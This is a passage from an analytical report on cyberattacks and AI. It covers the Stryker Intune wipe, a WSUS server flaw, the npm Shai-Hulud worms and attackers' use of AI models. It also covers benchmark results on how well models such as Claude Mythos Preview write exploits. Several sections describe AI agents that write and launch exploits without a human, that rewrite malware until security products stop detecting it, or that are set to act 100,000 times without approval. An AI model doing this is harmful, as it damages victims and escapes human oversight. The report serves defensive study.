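On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains used by Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. Someone had used one of them to claim credit for the attack in Handala's name. The FBI affidavit behind the seizure does not name the victim, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that the details match Stryker. Handala had a website running again almost at once, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after US seizes domains* (2026). US prosecutors later charged a group of Iranian hackers, but the charges that Defense One (2026) reported in August concern a firm called Mabna and a separate campaign, and don't explain how anyone got into Stryker.

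Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) repeated for several days that the company had found no malware. On 23 March, Stryker corrected this, saying that its investigation with Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, inside or outside the company. Stryker also reported no sign that the intruders had gone after its customers, suppliers or partners.

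Many articles written before 23 March say the attack involved no malware, which is no longer accurate. But Stryker's correction doesn't contradict the central claim that the wipes came through Intune. Stryker describes the file as a way to run commands unnoticed, not as what erased its laptops. The Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack", which would suggest that malware did the erasing. However, it used that phrase four days before Stryker's correction and gave no technical details, so it may have meant only a destructive cyberattack. The two unnamed sources agree that the wipes came through Intune. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that researchers at Cisco Talos also thought it likely that the attackers had reached the Intune console.

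After the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, with contributions from Stryker and Microsoft, advising organisations to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. This advice indirectly adds to the evidence that the attackers wiped the devices through Intune, because it would make little sense if they had used another method.

### What the wipe stopped

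The attack disrupted manufacturing and shipping and took down Stryker's electronic ordering systems, so sales representatives took orders by hand where they could. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Lobo told investors that the company couldn't make products for almost three weeks. Stryker was fully operational again in the week of 1 April.

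Stryker makes some implants for individual patients, and in the week of 16 March shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some of the operations that needed them. Lobo also acknowledged that the company lost some urgent cases because its representatives could not get into hospitals. Most hip and knee surgery was less exposed to the delays because Stryker keeps much of the stock for it at the hospitals.

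The wipe did not affect Stryker's medical products, which run on customers' own servers or in Amazon's or Google's cloud, separate from the company's internal Microsoft systems. The attack still interfered with emergency care in Maryland. Prosecutors wrote that some hospitals suspended their connections to Stryker for fear that the attack would reach them, and that clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions. Stryker told customers that LIFENET, its system for transmitting emergency patients' data, was working normally, and that some hospitals might have paused their transmissions. If both accounts are right, at least part of the harm came from precautions against an attack that could not have reached the hospitals, though they had no way of knowing that at the time.

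Rebuilding the fleet was probably slow because the attackers had wiped the laptops using the same management system that a company would normally use to set them up again. According to employees' posts, Stryker told staff to remove Intune from their personal devices. Some employees also couldn't log in to their accounts, because the wipe had erased the phone app that confirmed their identity. Stryker later reported that its teams had managed to "regain access" to its systems, which may refer to this login problem or may mean that the intruders had locked administrators out.

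The financial damage looks small for three weeks without production. Healthcare Dive reports that sales grew 2.6% in the first quarter, compared with 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of 2025. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that organic sales (which exclude acquisitions and currency changes) were about $317 million below analysts' expectations. Stryker expects to make up most of the lost sales later in the year and has kept its 2026 forecast. Even if it recovered none of the $317 million, the loss would be about $4,000 per wiped device, compared with the roughly $17,000 per machine that Halstead and Righetti calculated for NotPetya. The comparison is loose because the $4,000 excludes repair costs and any losses to hospitals.

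### What the attackers had to be able to do

The reported method needed no exploit or malware on Stryker's devices. Researchers at the security company Halcyon, cited in TechTarget's *News brief*, said that such an attack requires the privileges of an Intune administrator or a Global Administrator. Anyone with those privileges could have ordered the wipe.

Once the intruders had the account, therefore, their skill at writing exploits didn't limit what they could do. Whether it mattered earlier is unclear, because Stryker's updates don't explain how they got the account. They could have tricked an administrator into giving up a password, bought a stolen one, or exploited a flaw in another system and worked their way up. Organisations lose passwords so often that an exploit seems the least necessary of these methods. Still, the Stryker case doesn't prove that attackers don't need exploits,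 because the intruders may have used one to get the account.

The SolarWinds spies used their access sparingly, but whoever attacked Stryker apparently sent the most destructive command available to every device they could, and gave up their access in a single night. The damage stayed within the company because the account had no power outside it.

### A flaw in the update server

Windows Server Update Services, or WSUS, is a central deployment system for Microsoft updates. One server downloads the updates from Microsoft, stores them and passes them on to an organisation's machines, so that each computer does not have to download them separately. In October 2025, attackers found a way into WSUS that required no password.

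The flaw, CVE-2025-59287, lay in how the server handled data received over the network. A stranger could run commands on the server with SYSTEM privileges by sending it specially prepared data. Unit 42's *Microsoft WSUS Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59287) Actively Exploited in the Wild* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected versions of Windows Server from 2012 to 2025, but only on machines where administrators had switched WSUS on.

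Microsoft released a patch on 14 October that did not fully fix the problem. Researchers then published a technical analysis, and someone posted demonstration code for an exploit on GitHub. Microsoft released an emergency update on 23 October. Huntress' *Exploitation of Windows Server Update Services Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-59287)* dates the first attacks the company saw to 23:34 UTC that day and reports four affected customers. The next day, CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, as it announced in *Microsoft Releases Out-of-Band Security Update to Mitigate Windows Server Update Service Vulnerability* (2025).

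Because the first patch was incomplete, the flaw doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of zero-day and N-day. An administrator who installed the October updates on the first day was still vulnerable nine days later. When the attacks that Huntress saw began, a full patch had existed for less than a day. The flaw was therefore technically an N-day, but most victims were hardly better off than they would have been with a zero-day.

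Attackers mainly used the servers to gather information. Sophos' *Windows Server Update Services WSUS vulnerability abused to harvest sensitive data* describes a wave of attacks on 24 October that lasted several hours and hit customers in a range of industries. Briefly's *Microsoft WSUS attacks hit 'multiple' orgs, Google warns* summarises remarks by Google's threat researchers, who saw a group they call UNC6512 explore victims' networks and take data from them.

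The greater fear was that an attacker would gain full control of the server and send malicious updates to the computers that rely on it. MS-ISAC's *A Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Server Update Services (WSUS)* (2025), an advisory from a US centre that shares threat information with state and local governments, warned of this. None of the attacks that Huntress, Sophos or Google described went that far, but their reports cover only the first days, so it may have happened later. Controlling the server also doesn't automatically make Windows computers accept whatever it offers, because they normally check that an update carries a signature they trust. The thefts may have been early steps that defenders interrupted, since an intruder who has just arrived in an unfamiliar network would probably look around first.

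There were also few targets. Huntress expected limited exploitation because organisations seldom expose WSUS to the internet. ITPro's *CISA issues alert after botched Windows Server patch exposes critical flaw* quotes Huntress's count of about 25 susceptible machines among all its partners.

### Which route better exploits would ease

A model that writes exploits well would help attackers most when the server itself has a flaw. It might not have helped much in October 2025, since anyone could download the demonstration code and adapt it. It would help more when nobody has published such code, because an attacker could produce an exploit without waiting for a researcher to work out how. More attackers could then exploit the flaw, and defenders would have fewer days to install the patch.

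It could also matter for the many update servers that can be reached only from an organisation's internal network. An intruder who has taken over one employee's laptop can often reach those servers, and could then use a working exploit to take over the server that updates all the other laptops.

AI's ability to write exploits is far less useful to an attacker who relies on stolen access, although AI could help that attacker search a network quickly for useful passwords. Maniath and Jasmin (2026) report in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* that attackers have already used AI to break into Linux servers faster. Faster intrusions would help whether an attacker steals access or exploits a flaw, and they don't necessarily require better exploits.

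The remedies also differ. A complete patch permanently closes a flaw in the server on every machine that installs it, but patching can't stop a thief from using a valid administrator's account. A company that replaces one stolen password can lose another the following week. An order from such an account also looks like ordinary administration until someone notices that its scale or timing is unusual, such as an order to wipe 80,000 devices at five in the morning.

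The biggest difference may be how easily an attacker can repeat the attack. The administrator's account at Stryker was useless against any other company, whereas an exploit for an update server works against every organisation that runs the same unpatched software and leaves the server where the attacker can reach it. If AI makes exploits easy to produce, it also makes the attack easy to repeat, although the attacker still has to reach each server and then do something with it.

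### From one organisation to millions of machines

Either kind of attack normally stays within one organisation, so an attacker would need about 106 attacks as large as the one on Stryker to reach the 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike's faulty file disabled. Most organisations have far fewer devices, so the actual number would be much higher. Each attack would also alert other companies, as the one on Stryker did within hours.

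An attacker who wants millions of machines at once therefore needs a supplier that many organisations share, as REvil had on a smaller scale with Kaseya. The attacker could use stolen administrative rights instead of an exploit. Jones (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, reports that managed service providers blamed compromised credentials for a series of break-ins that October. The intruder used them to enter tenants, the separate areas of Microsoft's cloud where each customer keeps its accounts and data. Someone who gained a Global Administrator's rights in many tenants could repeat the Stryker wipe in each of them. It is unclear whether this intruder had such rights.

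Microsoft is a shared supplier, since it runs the servers behind Intune for all its customers. A flaw that let one customer's administrator send commands to another customer's devices would remove the boundary that confined the damage to Stryker. Microsoft could repair such a flaw centrally, without waiting for thousands of administrators to install a patch as they had to with WSUS. But Intune can erase a large fleet in about three hours, so Microsoft would have to act very quickly.

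## The npm worms and attackers' use of AI

npm, the world's largest registry of JavaScript packages, is another supplier that many organisations share. Since September 2025, a series of worms has spread through it. Most needed no exploit because they stole the credentials that developers use to publish their software. There is weak evidence that AI helped write the first worm. There is much stronger evidence that attackers use AI in other ways, mainly from companies that run AI models or investigate break-ins.

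### How Shai-Hulud spread

The first worm's creators named it Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*. Unit 42 (2025) thinks the attack may have begun with messages that impersonated npm and asked developers to update their login settings. The attackers could then use a developer's account to publish a new version of a package with the worm inside.

When someone installed that version, the worm searched their machine for passwords and access tokens, which let a program log in without a password. It sent what it found to the attackers and posted it publicly under the victim's own account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. If it found a token for npm, it added itself to the victim's other packages and published new versions of them.

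Shai-Hulud therefore combined the two routes to mass infection. It copied itself as worms do, but each stolen token also gave it control of a small part of a central deployment system. WannaCry's developers apparently had to wait for a leaked exploit before their ransomware could spread, whereas Shai-Hulud's creators may have needed only to trick one developer with a fake message, because npm accepts a new version from anyone with a valid token.

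Installing updates promptly increased the risk of compromise. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) advised organisations to stay on package versions released before 16 September and to replace all developer credentials.

A second version followed in November 2025. It ran earlier in the installation, which according to Unit 42 exposed many more developers' machines and build servers. If it found no credentials, or could not send them out, it tried to delete everything in the user's home directory.

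### The worms of 2026

The attacks became more frequent in spring 2026. Unit 42 attributes several of them to a group called TeamPCP. In April, the group attacked four packages that programmers use to build software for SAP's business systems, which together had about 570,000 downloads a week.

On 11 May the group attacked TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites, without stealing a credential first. It combined three weaknesses in the project's automated build system, which published the malware as if it were an ordinary release. Within six minutes there were 84 malicious files across 42 packages. By the end of the day the worm had reached 169 npm packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. The TanStack packages carried valid certificates of origin because the project's real build system had built the packages. SolarWinds' customers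 had the same problem in 2020, when an update that already contained the backdoor carried a genuine signature.

The next evening, someone published the worm's source code on GitHub. It did not stay up, but Unit 42 considers the code to have been public since then and warns against blaming TeamPCP for every later attack that resembles it. On 19 May, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. Many of the packages belonged to @antv, a family of charting tools. On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to compromise at least 32 of the company's packages.

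Another worm, ChainDrop, appeared in August. According to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026), npm now holds every new version of a package for five to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it. In September, four packages carrying exactly the same malware as the @antv attack got past this new scanner. Researchers had published a digital fingerprint of the malware months earlier, so it should have been one of the easiest to catch.

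The attacks continued into the autumn. On 8 October, attackers published a malicious version of a package from Tensorlake, a company that hosts AI agents. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Later that month, researchers found a worm called testmetest and at first thought it had reached only the attackers' own accounts. The security company JFrog then found it in 42 GitHub repositories (stores of a project's code) belonging to 11 genuine owners, as ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports. Some of that activity dated back to July.

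Some of these worms also do damage when victims try to clean up. The version from 11 May checked every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's home directory if someone had cancelled it. Victims should normally cancel stolen credentials among their first steps, but victims of this worm had to remove the malware before doing so.

### Counting the victims

Infected packages are much easier to count than infected machines, but even the package counts differ. On 23 September 2025, CISA reported over 500 packages, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180. For ChainDrop, Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reported over 400 packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than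 three times as many on the same day. Some of these gaps may arise because some researchers count infected versions, and one package can have several.

| Date | Attack | Packages involved |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | over 500 (CISA) or over 180 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore) |
| 29 April 2026 | SAP tools | 4 (Unit 42) |
| 11 May 2026 | TanStack and others | 169 on the first day (Unit 42) |
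| 19 May 2026 | @antv and others | 323 (Unit 42) |
| 1 June 2026 | Red Hat | at least 32 (Unit 42) |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | over 400 (Muncaster) or over 1,300 (TechRadar) |
| October 2026 | testmetest | 25, some of them harmless decoys (ilSoftware.it) |

Download figures can make these attacks look far larger than they were. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline measure how popular the packages normally are, and most of those installs would have happened before the attack or after the cleanup. The Tensorlake package had about 12,000 downloads a week. If those were evenly spread, about 13 people or build servers fetched it in the 11 minutes before researchers noticed. One of the TanStack packages, which has about 12.7 million downloads a week, would have been downloaded about 14,000 times in the same 11 minutes. Even that is probably too high, since many projects stay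 on an older version until someone changes it.

Researchers have also counted the GitHub repositories that the worms created to hold stolen data. They found more than 2,500 after the @antv attack, which the security company StepSecurity, quoted in The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026), called a lower bound on the number of environments that lost credentials. But in November 2025 the worm created over 25,000 repositories for about 350 users, or roughly 70 each, so a count of repositories can be far higher than the number of people affected. It can also miss victims, because the May worm created a repository only as a fallback way to send data out.

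OpenAI is among the companies that confirmed exposure, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. Nobody knows how many machines the May attacks infected.

### Did AI write the worms?

Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that the creators of the first Shai-Hulud used a language model to help write one of its scripts, based on the script's comments and emojis. Language models often add both without being asked, and criminals have little reason to explain their code to readers. But many human programmers add them too. A lack of comments and emojis is also weak evidence that a human wrote the code, since anyone can delete them from a model's output.

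Even if Unit 42 is right, the worm may not have depended on AI. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes the original mechanism as straightforward, and a competent programmer could have written it alone. The model may have saved the worm's creators some time without giving them an ability they lacked. Since May 2026, newcomers have needed a model even less because they can copy the published source code.

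Other apparent signs of AI are misleading. In the TanStack attack, the malicious code change carried the name "claude", in imitation of Anthropic's coding assistant. The name isn't evidence of who wrote the change, and the attackers presumably chose it because developers are used to seeing it. Several of the worms also stole keys for AI services or hid in the settings of AI coding assistants so that they would run again, but this doesn't show that AI helped write them.

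One worm was designed to use a language model. In February 2026 the security company Socket found at least 19 malicious npm packages in a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026), the malware contained a component that would use a locally run model to rewrite the malware's code so that security software would not recognise it. The component was switched off in every package that Socket found. It is evidence of what the creators intended, but nobody has seen it work in an attack.

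### What Anthropic's banned accounts show

A company that runs an AI model can see what its users ask for, so it doesn't have to guess from the style of the code whether an attacker used the model. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques.

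About two thirds of them, 560, had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network. Relatively little of the work in the sample involved cloud infrastructure or Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts. An attacker trying to take over an organisation's central deployment system will often have to deal with one or the other.

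Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Because they added the points instead of multiplying them, an account could get a substantial score without any known victim. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

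In the first six months, 33% of the accounts had a score of medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56% did.

That increase could come from a change in attackers' behavior or in which attackers Anthropic catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude has 1,000 malicious users in each half of the year, 300 of them medium risk or higher. In the first half, Anthropic catches 100 of those 300 and 200 of the other 700, so a third of the banned accounts are medium risk or higher. It then improves its detection of dangerous users, and in the second half it catches 250 of the 300 and 200 of the other 700. The share rises to 250 out of 450, or 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

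Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to changes in what the attackers wanted. Searches for valid accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common, which suggests that attackers were using AI at later stages of their operations. This is useful evidence, though a detector that Anthropic designed to find activity inside networks would also have produced some of that shift. The typical number of techniques per account stayed at 16.

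Even with better detection at Anthropic, the sample would leave out everyone who uses another company's model or runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Careful attackers have a good reason to run their own model, since no developer can watch or ban them. The sample may therefore miss some of the most capable attackers, and it can't show what share of all attacks involve AI.

### Exploits that attackers wrote with AI

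Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are even less representative than the 832 accounts because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones, but a single well-documented case is enough to show that a type of misuse is possible.

One of them involves a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a political cause in spring 2026. The hacker used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. The exploit created an administrator account without valid credentials, and it worked on at least four victims' websites. The flaw presumably had no patch, which would make this a zero-day that an attacker exploited with AI's help. The evidence of AI use is much stronger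 than emojis in a script, because Anthropic could see the exploit being developed. As far as is known, though, the exploit gave control of a website but not high privileges on the machine behind it, so it would not meet GovAI's definition of an elite exploit.

A Chinese-speaking group, whose operators included two undergraduates, worked on a larger scale. It set up Claude to search for flaws and write exploits around the clock, even when the operators were away. In one month, one of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances, such as the devices that connect a company's network to the internet. The group also found several unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Anthropic's account describes attempts to use the appliance exploits against government organisations in several countries. The group concentrated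 its hands-on intrusions on victims in China.

The choice of a security product is worrying because such products run with high privileges on whole fleets of machines, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. But a flaw in the program on each machine doesn't give an attacker control of the vendor's update channel, so to reach a whole fleet, the attacker would need another way to deliver the exploit to every machine.

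Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers also found attackers automating N-day exploits, using a system of AI agents discovered on an unprotected server. When the maker of a popular web application released a patch, the agents compared the old and new code, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop. The server also held data stolen from victims, but it is unclear how many break-ins the agents carried out by themselves. The project was described as a pilot in one file on the server.

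This is the more immediate problem for defenders. Anyone can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and if an attacker can use that to write an exploit within hours, defenders have little time to install the patch. Administrators of Windows update servers had less than a day to do so in October 2025.

However, AI-written exploits often fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. Security teams still had to spend time checking each one.

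Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have contributed, but the count doesn't show who or what wrote the exploits. It also covers only one month, and the number of disclosed flaws was rising quickly that year too.

### Stolen access remains the usual way in

Anthropic's report describes a set of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 corporate tenants in Microsoft's cloud. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

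These attackers wanted data to sell or use for extortion. Anthropic doesn't report that any of the tokens carried the administrator rights needed for a wipe like the one at Stryker.

Anthropic concludes that AI adds more danger by making every stage of an attack faster and cheaper than by mass-producing exploits. Halstead and Righetti consider elite exploits the main bottleneck. Both views could be right, because they concern different attacks. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy data on huge numbers of machines, while Anthropic mostly saw thieves and spies, who can choose victims with weak security and need only a few successes. None of Anthropic's cases involved releasing a worm, so they can't settle what would limit one.

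The same report describes Russian-speaking spies who used AI agents to check whether security products had started to detect their malware. When a product detected it, the agents modified the malware until it was undetected again. A published fingerprint is much less useful against attackers who can do this, and npm's scanner failed to stop even malware whose fingerprint had not changed.

### Mandiant's minus seven days

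Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, calculates a mean "time-to-exploit", the time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports that this mean has fallen to minus seven days. People sometimes cite the figure as proof that AI has sped up exploit writing.

It cannot prove that by itself. A flaw has a negative time-to-exploit only if attackers used it before the patch existed, so those attackers can't have worked from the patch. A negative mean therefore indicates that zero-days strongly affect the average. In the following invented example, attackers exploited four of ten flaws before the patch and six after it.

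| Situation | Four zero-days | Six N-days | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 days before the patch | 15 days after | −7 days |
| AI speeds up exploit writing from patches | 40 days before | 5 days after | −13 days |
| Makers take longer to release patches for the zero-days | 55 days before | 15 days after | −13 days |

The mean falls by the same amount in the last two rows, although AI plays no part in the last one. A mean of minus seven also doesn't imply that attackers typically strike a week before the patch, since none of the ten flaws in the example was exploited close to a week before its patch.

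A better test would exclude zero-days and track how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after the patch is released. If that time shrank as models improved, AI would be a plausible explanation, although more published demonstration code could have the same effect. The minus seven figure comes from Mandiant's annual report for 2026, which probably relies on attacks from 2025. If so, those attacks came before most of the improvement in exploit writing that Halstead and Righetti describe.

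### No confirmed AI-run worm

As of December 2026, no public report confirms that attackers have released a worm directed by an AI model, or that they have used AI to take over an endpoint management system or a vendor's update channel. The first Shai-Hulud may count as an AI-assisted worm in a weaker sense, if Unit 42 is right about the script.

Symantec's researchers found something close to an AI-run worm in summer 2026. They had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service, and an attacker tried to use it to run an autonomous agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. These included breaking into systems, stealing credentials, installing cryptocurrency-mining software and reinfecting cleaned machines. But the honeypot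 did not execute the attacker's tools, so the researchers could not see how well the agent would have worked. The agent also depended on AI models running on other people's machines, and a defender could cut off that access.

In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, outside experts responding to Anthropic's research on self-replicating AI models still expected such models to arrive in the future. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, believes they will come but doubts they will do anything new. He expects them to change the costs for attackers and defenders, because AI could adapt malware to unfamiliar devices, which people now do by hand.

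The October 2026 break-ins through ConnectWise, which sells software to managed service providers, apparently needed no such advance. Huntress counted nearly 1,000 tenants involved and more than 300 successful logins, not all of which led to a confirmed compromise, according to the consulting firm Ankura (2026). The compromised credentials belonged to applications that the tenants already trusted, so the intruders could get past the second login step that protects human users.

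## Claude Mythos Preview and tests of exploit writing

Real attacks are poor evidence of how well AI models write exploits, because investigators rarely know what the attacker asked the model to do or how often it failed. In a laboratory test, researchers choose the flaw, limit the model's effort and check whether its exploit works. Results in these tests improved suddenly with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected companies and open-source developers.

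### What a test measures

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. For each flaw, the model received a version of V8 with the flaw, the patch that fixed it, a short description and standard programming tools. It could take up to 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one action, such as running a command. Every model had three separate attempts at each flaw, and Lee and Brumley counted the attempt that got furthest.

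The test set its limit in turns because a limit in dollars would have penalised models with higher prices. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, while one by the cheapest model cost less than a dollar. Three attempts by Mythos Preview at each of the 41 flaws would therefore cost about $25,000.

The result also depends on which protections the researchers leave on. Two of the most important are V8's heap sandbox and the browser's process sandbox. The heap sandbox is a closed-off area of memory that is meant to contain the damage when someone corrupts V8 from inside. The process sandbox keeps everything that handles a web page away from the user's files. Lee and Brumley left the heap sandbox on but ran V8 outside the browser, so there was no process sandbox. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, compare a complete success in this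 test to taking over one browser tab.

A model can make a lot of progress without producing anything an attacker could use. If it makes V8 crash, it has found the flaw and can trigger it, but the victim only loses a tab. With partial control, it can read or change memory that should be off limits, first within the heap sandbox and then beyond it. The attack is complete only when V8 runs commands that the attacker chose. ExploitBench divides this progression into 16 steps in five tiers. For each stage, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached it at least once.

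| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Partial control inside the heap sandbox | Partial control outside it | Ran its own commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 did about three quarters as well as Mythos Preview at triggering the flaw, but it completed no attack in the main test and only one when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

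A program grades each exploit in three rounds, changing the memory layout between them, and gives credit only if the exploit works in all three. Models submitted 429 attempted exploits that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit.

### The Firefox comparison

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) then asked the model to exploit these flaws, as they describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. A successful exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine. They ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and got two working exploits. They called these crude because they worked only in a test environment without the browser's process sandbox.

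A month later, Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview the same task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits and partial control in 29 further runs. The test again ran without the process sandbox and other protections, so none of these exploits alone would have taken over the computer of someone using the real browser.

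The figure of 181 is the number of successful runs, not the number of exploitable flaws. According to Anthropic's system card for the model (a report on its abilities and risks), the researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and ran Mythos Preview five times on each group, or 250 times in all. The model could look at every crash and pick the most promising. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, whichever group it started from.

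When the researchers removed those two flaws, complete exploits fell from 72.4% of runs to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the system card's charts. The model still got at least partial control in about 85% of runs in each version of the test. Across both versions, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

An attacker needs only one good flaw, so the ability to choose it from 50 groups of crashes is useful in itself. But the 72% figure does not mean that Mythos Preview can exploit 72% of the flaws in Firefox.

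The test has little room left to measure improvement in newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 245 complete exploits in 250 runs for Claude Mythos 5.1, 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Opus 5 got at least partial control in 87% of runs and Mythos 5 in 90%, so they differed mostly in how often they turned partial control into a complete exploit.

Separately from this test, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. This shows that the model can escape the kind of sandbox that the test left out. But they describe only one such exploit and don't report how many attempts it took, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They also withheld the technical details because the browser's maker had not yet released a patch.

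### Five levels of severity

The Firefox test started from crashes that another model had found, but in a second test Anthropic's models had to find the flaws themselves. The researchers took roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that continually feeds software unusual input to see whether it breaks. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a project accepts input. They graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, an ordinary crash, to 5, a crash that lets the attacker redirect the program to any point in memory.

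Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a few at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the two older models each reached level 5 once, but Carlini and colleagues put those results at level 3.

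This test didn't include a browser sandbox either, because each entry point feeds data directly to one component of a program. Level 5 is also one step short of a working exploit. In ExploitBench, redirecting the program is the step just before running the attacker's commands, and GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one flaw in the main test without completing the attack. Mythos Preview completed the attack on all 18 flaws where it could redirect the program, so its ten level 5 results are probably close to working exploits.

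The model succeeded in only ten of 7,000 runs, but the result is still alarming because all ten targets had the latest patches, so the flaws were presumably zero-days. A patient attacker could run the model on thousands of programs and ignore the failures.

Anthropic has since reduced the test to about 830 entry points where a crash is known to be possible. Mythos 5.1 reached the top level on 17 of them, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. All three found some flaw in about 80% of trials, so a test of flaw-finding alone would not have shown that Mythos 5.1 reached the top level about four times as often as Opus 5.

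### From a patch to an exploit in hours

Because a patch reveals where the flaw was, the owners of unpatched machines depend on attackers needing time to write an exploit.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of that time Anthropic's models need. The researchers started with 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. They gave the model the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and the engine before and after the patch. The model had no internet access, no official description of the flaw and no example of how to trigger it. Each attempt could use up to three million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The researchers tested the engine on its own, again without the browser's process sandbox.

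Mythos Preview triggered a crash for 14 of the 18 patched flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, and 13 of them took no more than 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 did so for 11 flaws and Opus 4.5 for 2.

The researchers then gave each model its best crash for each flaw and three attempts to turn it into a working exploit. The exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript programs can't normally open, and it had to fail on the patched version. Mythos Preview wrote 8 working exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 wrote two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each.

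For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the models had to work without the source code. The researchers gave them the program files from before and after each patch, an automatic comparison of the two, and Microsoft's public notice. The models tried their exploits on a live Windows server, where they started as a user with few rights and succeeded if they gained SYSTEM privileges.

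| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows kernel, 21 patches |
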